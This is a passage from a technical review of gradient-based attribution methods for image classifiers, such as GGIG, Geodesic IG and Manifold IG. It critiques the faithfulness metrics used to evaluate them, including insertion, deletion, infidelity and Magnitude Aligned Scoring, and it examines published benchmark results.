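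Rahman and colleagues suspected that this applies only to shallow networks. To test deep ones, they replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs with a black-and-white checkerboard and computed maps for Inception v3. The edge detector marked the sharp lines of the checkerboard. The vanilla gradient, IG and GGIG mostly left the background blank and highlighted parts of the object. Rahman and colleagues concluded that saliency methods do not act as edge detectors on well-trained deep networks, and that GGIG retained the learned concepts most accurately.

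The first conclusion is reasonable if it means only that these maps do more than mark every edge in the image. The methods could still favour edges within the object. For example, a method that found the object and then traced its outline would pass the test, even if the network relied on the colour of the animal's coat.

The experiment also lacks a control. Running the same pictures through an untrained Inception v3 would show whether training keeps the checkerboard out of the maps. If the checkerboard filled the untrained network's maps, Rahman and colleagues would have good evidence that the methods reflect learned behaviour.

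A blank background is harder to interpret for GGIG than for the other two methods, because it could mean either that the checkerboard has no effect on the logit or that it lowers the logit. The vanilla gradient can show a lowering effect as negative values, but GGIG's maximum tends to discard them. GGIG's cleaner background is therefore weak evidence that it represents the network more accurately.

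### Purity on the half-moons

When a network has only two input features, researchers can examine its output everywhere and work out what some of the attribution scores should look like. Salek and Enguehard did this for Geodesic IG on the two crescents of the half-moons problem, using 8,000 points for training and 2,000 for testing. The baseline was a point where the network's output for the upper crescent is near zero.

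Each point's score is the sum of the absolute attributions of its two coordinates. Purity is the share of points in the top-scoring half that the network assigns to the upper crescent. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5.

Salek and Enguehard repeated this with increasing noise in the positions of the points, from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.65, and reported the area under the curve of purity against noise. The noise range is 0.60 wide and purity cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible area is 0.60. Dividing each area by 0.60 gives the average purity.

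| Method | Area under the purity curve | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, graph version | 0.531 | 88.5% |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 86.7% |
| Geodesic IG, energy version | 0.504 | 84.0% |
| IG | 0.487 | 81.2% |
| Enhanced IG | 0.470 | 78.3% |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 60.2% |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 54.7% |
| Random | 0.299 | 49.8% |

The graph version, which finds the shortest chain of sampled points, came first. It beat occlusion, which covers up a feature and records how the output changes, by less than two percentage points. Salek and Enguehard averaged over five runs and found that the graph version's advantage grows with the noise. The energy version beat IG by only about three points, which they attribute to the difficulty of tuning it. They could use only the energy version on photographs, so the graph version's first place is little evidence of how well Geodesic IG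 performs there.

Guided IG did surprisingly badly, scoring only about ten points above chance. This result may not carry over to photographs either, because Guided IG works by choosing which features to move first, and here it has only two to choose from.

Purity also ignores how a method divides each point's total attribution between the coordinates, because it uses only the total. Suppose a method always gave the first coordinate the whole change in output and the second coordinate 0. Its totals would rank the points in the same order as the network's own output, so it would reach the maximum purity of 0.60 if the network assigned half of the points to each crescent. Yet its attributions would be wrong whenever the second coordinate mattered.

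Purity detects cancellation, which Salek and Enguehard's No-Cancellation Completeness is meant to rule out. When positive and negative scores offset each other, the sum of their absolute values is too high and the point moves up the ranking. The test therefore fairly checks whether Geodesic IG does what they designed it to do, but it favours their view of what a good attribution is.

### Attacks on the map

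To test Manifold IG, Zaher and colleagues changed photographs imperceptibly so that their IG maps imitated those of unrelated images. The attack searches for an altered image x̃ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖A(x̃) − A(x_target)‖² + λ(F(x̃) − F(x))²

A is the IG map and x_target is the unrelated image. The second term keeps the output close to its original value, and λ sets the weight of that term.

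Such attacks are possible because a function's slope can change sharply while its value barely changes. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) changes an output by at most 0.01, but moving x by about 0.003 can change the ripple's slope from 10 to −10. If x were the only feature, completeness would protect IG, because its single score must equal the change in output. With 150,000 features, an attacker can shift credit between pixels without changing the total.

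On pet photographs classified by VGG-16, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.43 for IG and 0.87 for Manifold IG. Because the attack targeted IG's path, any method that computes its gradients at different images has an advantage. Smooth IG, which averages IG's maps over noisy copies of the photograph, reached 0.64. It achieved almost half of Manifold IG's improvement over IG without using an autoencoder or a curved path.

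The autoencoder may account for much of the rest. Zaher and colleagues note that it can remove noise from an image, including changes made by an attacker. They did not attack Enhanced IG, which takes a straight path between the codes, so this test does not show how much the curve itself contributes.

They also measured how much small changes to the image, within a fixed distance, could alter each map when the changes weren't designed to imitate another map. On the pet images, the largest change was 0.87 for IG, 0.75 for Blur IG, 0.42 for Smooth IG and 0.17 for Manifold IG. This supports the claim that Manifold IG is more stable, although methods whose attributions are small overall tend to score better on this measure.

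Rahman and colleagues did not test GGIG against attacks. Because GGIG takes a maximum over the thousands of points it visits, some attacks would probably be easier than others. An attacker can make a background pixel stand out by creating a steep positive gradient at only one of those points, but hiding a pixel on the object requires lowering its gradient at every point where it is high.

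## Faithfulness scores from changing the input

Most papers that propose an attribution method test it by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. If an attribution map ranks pixels by how much the network relies on them, hiding the top pixels should lower the class score quickly, and revealing them on a blank image should raise it quickly. A program can repeat this test on thousands of photographs without anyone judging the maps by eye. Much of the published evidence for GGIG, Geodesic IG and Manifold IG consists of such faithfulness scores.

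### Insertion and deletion

The deletion test hides pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the insertion test reveals them in the same order. Each test plots the class probability after every step and reports the area under the curve. If pₖ is the probability after k of N pixels, the area is

(1/N) × (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2), with n = N

A good map has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

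Suppose an image has five pixels, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and a network gives the class "leopard" the probability

p = 0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

Pixels 1 and 2 could be the animal's two eyes, and pixel 3 could be its tail. Either eye is enough. The network ignores pixels 4 and 5. The table compares three maps that rank the pixels differently.

| Order of pixels | Probability during insertion | Insertion area | Probability during deletion | Deletion area |
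|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0, 0.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.74 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.38 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.74 |

Both tests give a poor score to the map that starts with the background, but they rank the other two differently. Insertion gives a better score to the map that starts with one eye and then the tail, because the second eye adds nothing once the first is visible. Deletion gives a better score to the map that starts with both eyes, because hiding only one has no effect.

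Some researchers instead hide the least important pixels first, in which case the probability should stay high if the map is good. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, hide at most 15% of the pixels, so their deletion score measures little of how a map ranks the rest. They also cite earlier work in which the scores depended heavily on whether hidden pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise. This is the baseline problem again, since black fill cannot hide a pixel that is already black.

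### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with thousands of pixels blacked out looks like nothing in the training data. This objection led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead. Hiding pixels adds sharp artificial edges, and the network's output for such a picture may be arbitrary. It can even add evidence for another class. For example, blacking out the left side of a handwritten 8 produces something close to a 3.

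This problem may affect some methods more than others. Scattered black dots create many more artificial edges than a compact black patch of the same total area, so a speckled map could get a good deletion score by damaging the picture more. That could be why the vanilla gradient beat both IG and Local Path Integration at deletion on ResNet-34. Gevaert and colleagues consider the size of the effect unclear, and their 15% limit is meant to reduce it.

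A common remedy is to replace hidden pixels with a blurred version of the photograph. In their insertion and deletion tests, Martino and Tschiatschek replace each hidden pixel with the average of a square around it, 23 pixels wide for a 224 by 224 image. They then rescale the class probability so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1. Blurring avoids black patches, but a photograph that is sharp in some places and blurred in others is still unusual. Blurring also preserves the colours of large areas, so the test mainly measures reliance on detail. Martino and Tschiatschek add that blurring may favour Blur IG, whose path consists of blurred copies of the image.

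Another remedy is to train a new network on the altered images. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) computes an attribution map for every training image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the results and measures its accuracy. Because this network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy. A larger drop counts in favour of the attribution method.

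However, the retrained network can use pixels that the original ignored. If two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first, a correct map ranks the first pixel highest. ROAR removes it, but the new network learns to use the second and accuracy stays the same, so the correct map looks worthless. Rahman and colleagues give this redundancy as a reason not to rely on ROAR. Gevaert and colleagues exclude ROAR from their benchmark because it measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which pixels a given network uses. They also point out that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If the map of a handwritten 3 covers exactly its strokes, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3.

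Retain and Retrain (RAR), from earlier work on brain imaging by Rahman and others, keeps only the top-ranked pixels and trains a new network on them. This solves the redundancy problem, because a single informative pixel is enough for high accuracy. But the position of the retained pixels can still reveal the label. For example, a useless attribution method could keep the top left corner for every predicted cat and the top right corner for every predicted dog, and the new network could then recover the original network's predictions perfectly.

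Both tests also need a lot of computation. GGIG takes an estimated six and a half minutes per image on ResNet-101, so producing maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take one processor about 16 years, not counting any retraining.

### Information curves and GGIG's scores

Rahman and colleagues tested GGIG with information curves, which Kapishnikov and others introduced in 2019 as a version of insertion with less unfamiliar images. The test blurs the whole photograph, then gradually sharpens its pixels again, starting with the top-ranked ones, and the network classifies each partly restored picture. The softmax information curve plots the median class probability over all photographs, and the accuracy information curve plots the share of pictures classified correctly. Each curve's score is the area under it.

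The horizontal axis shows how much information the picture contains, rather than how many pixels are sharp. The 2019 version estimates this from the compressed file size. Rahman and colleagues instead convert the picture to grey and compare its entropy with that of the fully blurred picture. Entropy usually means the spread of grey levels, −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of pixels at each level.

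If they used this formula, the change matters because the formula ignores where the pixels are. A picture whose left half is black and right half is white has an entropy of 1 bit per pixel, and so does one with the same pixels scattered at random. At 224 by 224 pixels, the first compresses to almost nothing, while the second needs about 6 kilobytes. Compressed size therefore penalises a map that restores isolated dots all over the photograph, but grey-level entropy does not.

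Entropy can also fall as detail returns. Blurring the half-black, half-white picture adds shades of grey along the border, and sharpening it removes them, so its curve would move backwards. Photographs are more varied and may rarely behave this way. Even so, scores on the new axis are not comparable with those from the original test.

GGIG has the highest score in all four comparisons. The IG in the table lacks its usual factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

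| Network and curve | Vanilla gradient | IG | GGIG | Edge detector | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, softmax | 0.337 | 0.409 | 0.576 | 0.384 | 0.201 |
| Inception v3, accuracy | 0.364 | 0.415 | 0.523 | 0.394 | 0.241 |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 0.271 | 0.315 | 0.469 | 0.355 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101, accuracy | 0.320 | 0.361 | 0.472 | 0.404 | 0.258 |

These are the best numbers in the GGIG paper, with large leads over IG of 0.108 to 0.167. They are harder to interpret because the edge detector, which never uses the network, beats the vanilla gradient on both networks and beats IG on ResNet-101 (0.355 against 0.315 for softmax and 0.404 against 0.361 for accuracy).

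This is probably because blurring mainly removes edges. Restoring them makes the object recognisable again to almost any image classifier, so a map can score well by marking edges that are informative in general. The edge detector achieves 49% to 68% of GGIG's improvement over random order, depending on the network and the curve. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a map reflects what this network uses.

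GGIG beats the edge detector in every comparison, so edges alone do not explain its scores. On ResNet-101, it leads the edge detector by 0.114 for softmax and 0.068 for accuracy, compared with leads of 0.154 and 0.111 over IG. Rahman and colleagues could have tested how much of the lead over the edge detector depends on the network by ranking the pixels with GGIG maps from a different classifier. If those maps scored almost as well on ResNet-101, GGIG would be finding generally useful detail.

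The handling of negative attributions could also have helped GGIG. If the test ranked pixels by absolute value, it would have restored some pixels early for IG and the vanilla gradient because those pixels strongly lower the class score. GGIG would largely have avoided this because its maximum discards most negative values.

### Comprehensiveness and log-odds

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the class probability after hiding the top k% of pixels:

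comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without its top k%)

Higher is better. Its counterpart, sufficiency, keeps only the top pixels and hides the rest:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only the top k% of x)

Lower sufficiency is better, because a good selection should support the prediction by itself. In the leopard example, selecting both eyes gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while selecting one eye and the tail gives 0.4 and 0. The first selection is therefore better on comprehensiveness and the second is better on sufficiency.

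The log-odds score also hides the top pixels but uses ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5 and negative below that. It gives more weight to changes when p is near 0 or 1. A fall in p from 0.55 to 0.46 lowers the log-odds by 0.36, while an equal fall from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers them by 2.40.

Salek and Enguehard used both scores to test Geodesic IG with a ConvNext classifier on 100 random photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled everyday scenes. They hid between 1% and 65% of the pixels, ranked by absolute attribution, and measured the area for each score. They reversed the sign of the log-odds area, so higher is better in both columns.

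| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 |
| Guided IG | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Geodesic IG improves comprehensiveness over random order by 0.11, about twice IG's improvement of 0.05. The results also fit the idea that avoiding steep gradients helps, though Guided IG, which has a similar aim, did slightly worse than IG.

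Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals, citing limited computing resources, and argue that the differences are large enough to be meaningful with 100 images. But whether 100 images are enough depends on how much the difference varies between images. If its standard deviation were 0.1, the lead of 0.06 over IG would have a 95% margin of about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would be about 0.08 and the lead could be due to chance. They could have estimated this variation from the 100 pairs of scores they already had, without computing any more maps.

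They also cite the agreement between the two scores as evidence that the improvement is robust, but the agreement adds little evidence because both scores are computed from the same class probability on the same altered pictures. They also slightly overstate the log-odds lead over the next best method as 15%. That is the lead over IG, but gradient times input came second, and the lead over it is 12.5%.

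They suggest using comprehensiveness or log-odds to tune β, which controls how strongly the path avoids steep gradients. The tuned method would then need to be tested on photographs not used for tuning, preferably with a different kind of score.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

All the scores so far use only the order of the pixels, so a map that gives one pixel 99% of the total and a map that spreads the total almost evenly can get the same score. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, therefore reports Magnitude Aligned Scoring alongside insertion and deletion. This score also measures whether the attributions are the right size relative to one another.

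For insertion, let M be the class probability after a step, rescaled to run from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the original. Let D be the share of the map's total absolute attribution that lies in the revealed pixels. The score at that step is

M − |M − D|

and for deletion, where D is the share that remains, it is

M + |M − D|

Both stay between 0 and 1, and the score is the area under the curve. A higher score is better for insertion and a lower one for deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek never let M fall during insertion or rise during deletion, so temporary reversals are ignored.

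In the leopard example, suppose the map ranks the pixels in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. If it gives pixel 1 a score of 0.6, pixel 3 a score of 0.4 and the rest 0, D equals M at every step and the faithfulness score is 0.82, the same as for ordinary insertion. If the pixel scores in that order are instead 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, the ranking is unchanged, but D rises more slowly than M and the faithfulness score falls to 0.54.

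When D is below M, the insertion score equals D, so a perfectly even map can never score above 0.5, however quickly the network recovers. This limit makes sense if a few pixels are enough for the prediction. But it also penalises a map that gives equal credit to many redundant pixels, even though the network may use them all.

Because D is a share of the total, multiplying a map by 10 does not change D. A blank map gets the worst possible scores, 0 for insertion and 1 for deletion.

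### Infidelity and the blank map

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict the size of the change in output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here φ is the map and I is a random change to the image. The sum is the change in output that the map predicts, and the bracket contains the actual change. Lower scores are better.

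The kind of change determines which map wins. If I is always the whole difference between the input and the baseline, a map scores 0 when its predicted contributions sum to the change in output, as in completeness. For very small changes to one pixel at a time, the best map is the vanilla gradient. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best map is SmoothGrad with the same noise, and the formula becomes

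infidelity(φ) = σ² × ‖φ − S‖² + R

where S is the SmoothGrad map and R is the same for every φ. With Gaussian noise, infidelity therefore measures how far a map is from SmoothGrad. In their own tests on MNIST, which used a noisy baseline, Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the vanilla gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

The distance depends on the map's scale as well as its pattern. The table uses F = 3x₁ + x₂ as an example, with independent noise of the same size in both features. It gives each map's infidelity in units of σ², before and after multiplying the map by the constant that minimizes infidelity.

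| Map | Infidelity | After the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the gradient | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 2), twice the gradient | 10 | 0 |
| (30, 10), ten times the gradient | 810 | 0 |
| (1, 3), the wrong order | 8 | 6.4 |
| (3, 10), IG at the input (1, 10) | 81 | 6.7 |
| (0, 0), a blank map | 10 | 10 |

Without rescaling, the map with the wrong order scores better than the doubled gradient, which has exactly the right proportions but is twice as large as it should be. A blank map ties with the doubled gradient and scores eight times better than IG. IG's scores are correct as contributions to the output of 13, but infidelity multiplies them by a change in the input as if they were gradients.

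In general, a blank map predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output:

infidelity(0) = average over I of (F(x) − F(x − I))²

With Gaussian noise, a map beats an all-zero map only if its distance from the SmoothGrad map is less than the SmoothGrad map's length. A method that produces large values can therefore fail even if it ranks every pixel correctly. GGIG is at particular risk because it keeps the largest derivative from thousands of points.

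Yeh and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling each map before computing its infidelity. If a map's predicted changes are a and the actual changes are d, the best factor is the average of a × d divided by the average of a². No rescaled map can then score worse than a blank one, because the factor can always be 0. But the best factor can be negative, so the map (−3, −1), which has every sign wrong, also gets a perfect score. Restricting the factor to positive numbers would prevent this.

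They also evaluated maps that include the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ separately from those that do not. For maps with the factor, they replaced I in the prediction with 1 for each removed pixel and 0 for the rest, so the prediction is the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Martino and Tschiatschek use the original signed maps without rescaling them, and they use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

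Infidelity replaced an older measure, Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and computes the correlation between their total attribution and the change in output. Yeh and colleagues switched from correlation, which does not depend on scale, to squared error, partly because squared error is easier to optimise.

Their evidence that infidelity matches what people learn from a map is limited. They trained two classifiers on pictures that combined a photograph with a caption, so that one relied on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then had to tell from the maps which half a classifier used. Accuracy was 47% with the vanilla gradient, 50% with its smoothed version, 53% with IG and 88% with the map that minimises infidelity. This matches the order of the infidelity scores, but the first three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and each figure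 is based on 32 answers. The last map also had an advantage, because the changes used to compute it covered exactly the two halves people had to choose between.

On ImageNet, after rescaling, guided backpropagation had a lower infidelity (0.15) than IG (0.24) or gradient times input (0.25), even though it largely rebuilds the input image. As with the edge detector, a map can predict the effect of hiding parts of a photograph fairly well because it shows where the visible structure is.

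### Manifold IG's infidelity

Zaher and colleagues do not mention any rescaling when they describe the measure, which makes Manifold IG's lead on infidelity harder to interpret.

| Method | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 7.65 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG | 6.41 | 12.19 |
| Smooth IG | 4.30 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 1.86 | 3.46 |

The table is missing a row for a blank map. If the output is a class probability, it can't change by more than 1, so a blank map's infidelity would be at most 1, which is better than all four methods on both datasets. If the output is a logit, a blank map's infidelity could be much higher, and Manifold IG's 1.86 might be very good.

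The higher-ranked methods may produce better maps, or only maps with smaller attributions. The four methods rank in the same order on Zaher and colleagues' stability measure, but that measure also favours small attributions. Rescaling each map before computing infidelity would show whether Manifold IG's advantage comes from the pattern of its attributions or only from their size.

### Why a better way to hide pixels is not enough

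Better blurring or retraining could make the altered images less of a problem, but different scores would still favour different maps. In the leopard example, insertion and deletion disagree even though the formula gives a sensible probability for every combination of visible pixels, so no picture is unfamiliar.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove the same for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For any two of these scores, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that they rank in opposite order. In experiments on eight datasets, Gevaert and colleagues also found that different scores seemed to measure different properties and that results from one dataset did not always carry over to another.

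Shanklin and colleagues write each score as a combination of three choices:

faithfulness = A over ω of ℓ(ω)

Here ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, ℓ is the rule for scoring the model's response, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Deletion compares the photograph with copies that lack its highest-ranked pixels and scores them by how low the probability is. Infidelity compares it with randomly changed copies and scores them by the error in the map's prediction. ROAR changes the model as well as the input, so it does not fit the formula.

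They argue that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, so measuring something more accurately cannot settle whether it is the right thing to measure. That depends on the purpose of the explanation. Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse a loan, which has to list the principal reasons. The length of that list and the rules about its content support some choices and leave others undecided.

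The same reasoning applies to photographs. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier would still recognise a product with its logo covered should hide the logo, as in the comprehensiveness test. To find out whether the logo alone is enough to trigger the prediction, the engineer should hide everything else, as in the sufficiency test. A map that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

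## What a 2026 comparison across six networks found

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten existing attribution methods, including GGIG and Geodesic IG. Their comparison appears to be the only published test of either GGIG or Geodesic IG by researchers other than the method's inventors.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six pretrained networks: four ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. Each method explains the network's top-ranked class for every photograph. Besides the methods already described, Martino and Tschiatschek included Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines sampled from a pool of reference images. They also tested Adversarial Gradient Integration, which follows adversarial changes to the image, and IG², which builds its path and baseline from a counterfactual version of the image.

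The researchers scored the maps by insertion and deletion with blurred fill, by Magnitude Aligned Scoring (which also accounts for the size of the attributions), and by infidelity. They also reported sparseness, which measures how much of a map's total comes from a few values.

FRInGe had an advantage in the comparison because Martino and Tschiatschek tuned it separately for each network on some of the test photographs, but report only one configuration of each rival method. They chose settings that gave good insertion, deletion and infidelity scores. They did not tune for Magnitude Aligned Scoring, so FRInGe's lead on that measure is not a direct product of tuning.

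Some rival methods were also set up very differently from the originals. The comparison ran Manifold IG with 12 points and at most three rounds of path adjustment, where Zaher and colleagues allowed 300. It also averaged the gradients of the class probability instead of integrating the logit along the path. Manifold IG's middling scores are therefore weak evidence about the method as published. For GGIG, the paper doesn't report the number of starting points, the number of ascent steps or the step size.

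The benchmark does not include a vanilla gradient, an edge detector or a random ordering of pixels, so it is hard to tell how much any method improves on a single gradient or on a map that ignores the network.

### GGIG against IG

Each cell gives GGIG's score first and IG's second. Higher is better for the two insertion columns, and lower is better for deletion and infidelity.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Magnitude-aligned insertion | Infidelity |
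|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.658 / 0.647 | 0.215 / 0.271 | 0.631 / 0.673 | 0.411 / 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.404 / 0.415 | 0.164 / 0.178 | 0.426 / 0.443 | 0.432 / 0.104 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.477 / 0.481 | 0.213 / 0.226 | 0.491 / 0.516 | 2.004 / 0.232 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.572 / 0.570 | 0.241 / 0.278 | 0.555 / 0.577 | 1.681 / 0.189 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.592 / 0.587 | 0.301 / 0.324 | 0.563 / 0.588 | 2.539 / 0.192 |
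| VGG-19 | 0.441 / 0.450 | 0.159 / 0.170 | 0.460 / 0.479 | 0.862 / 0.419 |

GGIG is better at deletion on all six networks, but the two methods' 95% intervals are clearly separated only on Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. The intervals treat each method separately, although both methods used the same photographs, so an image-by-image comparison would detect smaller differences. However, the six results are not independent, because they all use the same photographs and four of the networks are closely related.

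On insertion the two methods are practically tied, with three wins each and no gap larger than 0.011.

Part of GGIG's lead on deletion may come from its lack of negative attributions, because Martino and Tschiatschek rank pixels by absolute value. But the same effect should have helped GGIG on insertion too, so it cannot fully explain the lead.

GGIG loses on magnitude-aligned insertion on every network, even where it wins at ordinary insertion, probably because its maps are spread out. Their sparseness is 0.45 to 0.50, the lowest of all the methods on five of the six networks, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for IG. A map of pure Gaussian noise would get about 0.41. GGIG looked the least noisy in the pictures that Rahman and colleagues published, but many of those pictures kept only the top 5% or 10% of pixels, while Magnitude Aligned Scoring counts the whole map.

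GGIG's infidelity is 2 to 13 times IG's, probably because taking a maximum makes its values large. Infidelity does not distinguish well between the better methods. On Inception-v3, IG² and FRInGe tie for the best infidelity, at 0.020, although IG² has one of the worst insertion scores.

The comparison gives no reason to choose GGIG over SmoothGrad, which beats it on insertion, deletion, both magnitude-aligned scores and infidelity on every network. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scores 0.582 for insertion and 0.144 for deletion, against GGIG's 0.477 and 0.213. SmoothGrad also usually uses only 50 gradients, compared with 10,200 for GGIG at its published settings.

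### Where the other methods came

Averaging each method's scores over the six networks gives the following ranking by insertion.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Magnitude-aligned insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.651 | 0.145 | 0.643 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.627 | 0.154 | 0.637 |
| FRInGe | 0.601 | 0.191 | 0.661 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.165 | 0.576 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.562 | 0.176 | 0.544 |
| Guided IG | 0.559 | 0.206 | 0.575 |
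| Manifold IG | 0.527 | 0.255 | 0.552 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.546 |
| GGIG | 0.524 | 0.216 | 0.521 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.518 | 0.227 | 0.526 |
| IG² | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.535 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.473 | 0.276 | 0.492 |

Geodesic IG beats IG at insertion and deletion on all six networks. That agrees with the results of Salek and Enguehard, who tested it on 100 photographs with a different network and different scores. The results differ for Guided IG, which did slightly worse than IG in their test but here beats it at insertion and deletion on every network. SmoothGrad beats Geodesic IG on both measures on all six networks, with a small fraction of the computation.

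Geodesic IG's infidelity is very high, ranging from 3,810 on ResNet-18 to 6,290 on ResNet-152. The noise in this test has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the score is 0.0004 times the squared distance between the method's map and SmoothGrad's, plus a term common to all methods. The ResNet-18 score therefore means a distance of about 3,100. Every other method's map on that network is within about 33 of SmoothGrad's, so nearly all of Geodesic IG's distance must come from the large size of its attributions.

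The absolute attributions in a map add up to at least its length, so here they total roughly 3,000 or more, while an image classifier's logit usually changes by tens at most. Salek and Enguehard designed Geodesic IG to prevent such an excess. Martino and Tschiatschek do not explain the figure. The cause could be a jagged path on which pixels move back and forth, or a scaling mistake in the benchmark code. If it is only a scaling mistake, the insertion and deletion results still hold, because multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change how the pixels rank.

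### Blurred fill and Blur IG's lead

Blur IG has the best insertion and deletion scores of the ten existing methods on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek warn that the blurred fill may partly explain this lead.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) give evidence supporting this warning in *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using different fills such as black, the average colour, noise and local averages. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and the same happened with a vision transformer.

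The problem appears even in linear models, where different fills measure different kinds of importance. According to their analysis, IG and gradient times input are among the best possible methods when the test replaces hidden pixels with zeros. When it adds uniform noise to them instead, the best methods are the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad. In the earlier example of 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), setting x₂ to zero changes the output more than setting x₁ to zero, but adding noise to x₁ changes it more than adding the same noise to x₂.

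Insertion rankings were much steadier across eleven fills, but this reflects a weakness of the test. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, so a map scores well mainly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it.

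GGIG therefore consistently beats IG only on the measure that depends most on the fill, and Martino and Tschiatschek used only one fill for that measure. Repeating the deletion test with black, grey and noisy fills would show whether the advantage holds, and would also be a fairer test of Blur IG.

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the logits. This removes information better than the standard fills while staying closer to the training data. They argue against filling holes with a generative model, because it can put back what the test is supposed to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the test hides that snow, a generative model would fill the hole with more snow.

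### Geometry or smoothing

FRInGe has a higher magnitude-aligned insertion score than all ten existing methods on five of the six networks, and it beats both GGIG and Geodesic IG on all six. To find out which parts of the method are responsible, Martino and Tschiatschek compared four versions:

- Euclidean tracking follows FRInGe's sequence of target predictions but changes the image by ordinary gradient descent.
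- The unsmoothed Fisher–Rao version uses the pullback metric to choose each change to the image.
- The third version adds a term that gradually smooths the image.
- Full FRInGe also discourages speckled changes.

The table gives their magnitude-aligned insertion scores.

| Network | Euclidean tracking | Fisher–Rao, no smoothing | With image smoothing only | Full FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.414 | 0.399 | 0.461 | 0.597 |
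| ResNet-50 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 0.581 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.598 | 0.679 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.761 |
| VGG-19 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.478 | 0.588 |

Adding the pullback metric without smoothing lowers magnitude-aligned insertion on every network, by 0.007 to 0.015. Each difference is within the margin of error, but the direction is consistent, and the same is true of insertion, deletion and magnitude-aligned deletion. The unsmoothed version also does worse than plain IG at insertion and deletion on all six networks. Adding both smoothness terms then raises magnitude-aligned insertion by 0.080 to 0.198.

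This is strong evidence that the pullback metric alone does not produce FRInGe's good scores. It does not show that the metric is useless once smoothing is added, because Martino and Tschiatschek report no scores for Euclidean tracking with both smoothness terms. If that version matched full FRInGe, the pullback metric would add computation without improving the scores. Their closest test explains a single photograph using Euclidean tracking with only image smoothing, and the resulting map is speckled. They also tuned three of the four versions separately, so the columns differ in their tuned settings as well as in the feature each is named for.

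The ablation also doesn't test part of the geometry. Even Euclidean tracking uses target predictions on the Fisher–Rao geodesic from the model's original prediction towards the uniform distribution, so it is still an open question whether that path is better than averaging the two distributions.

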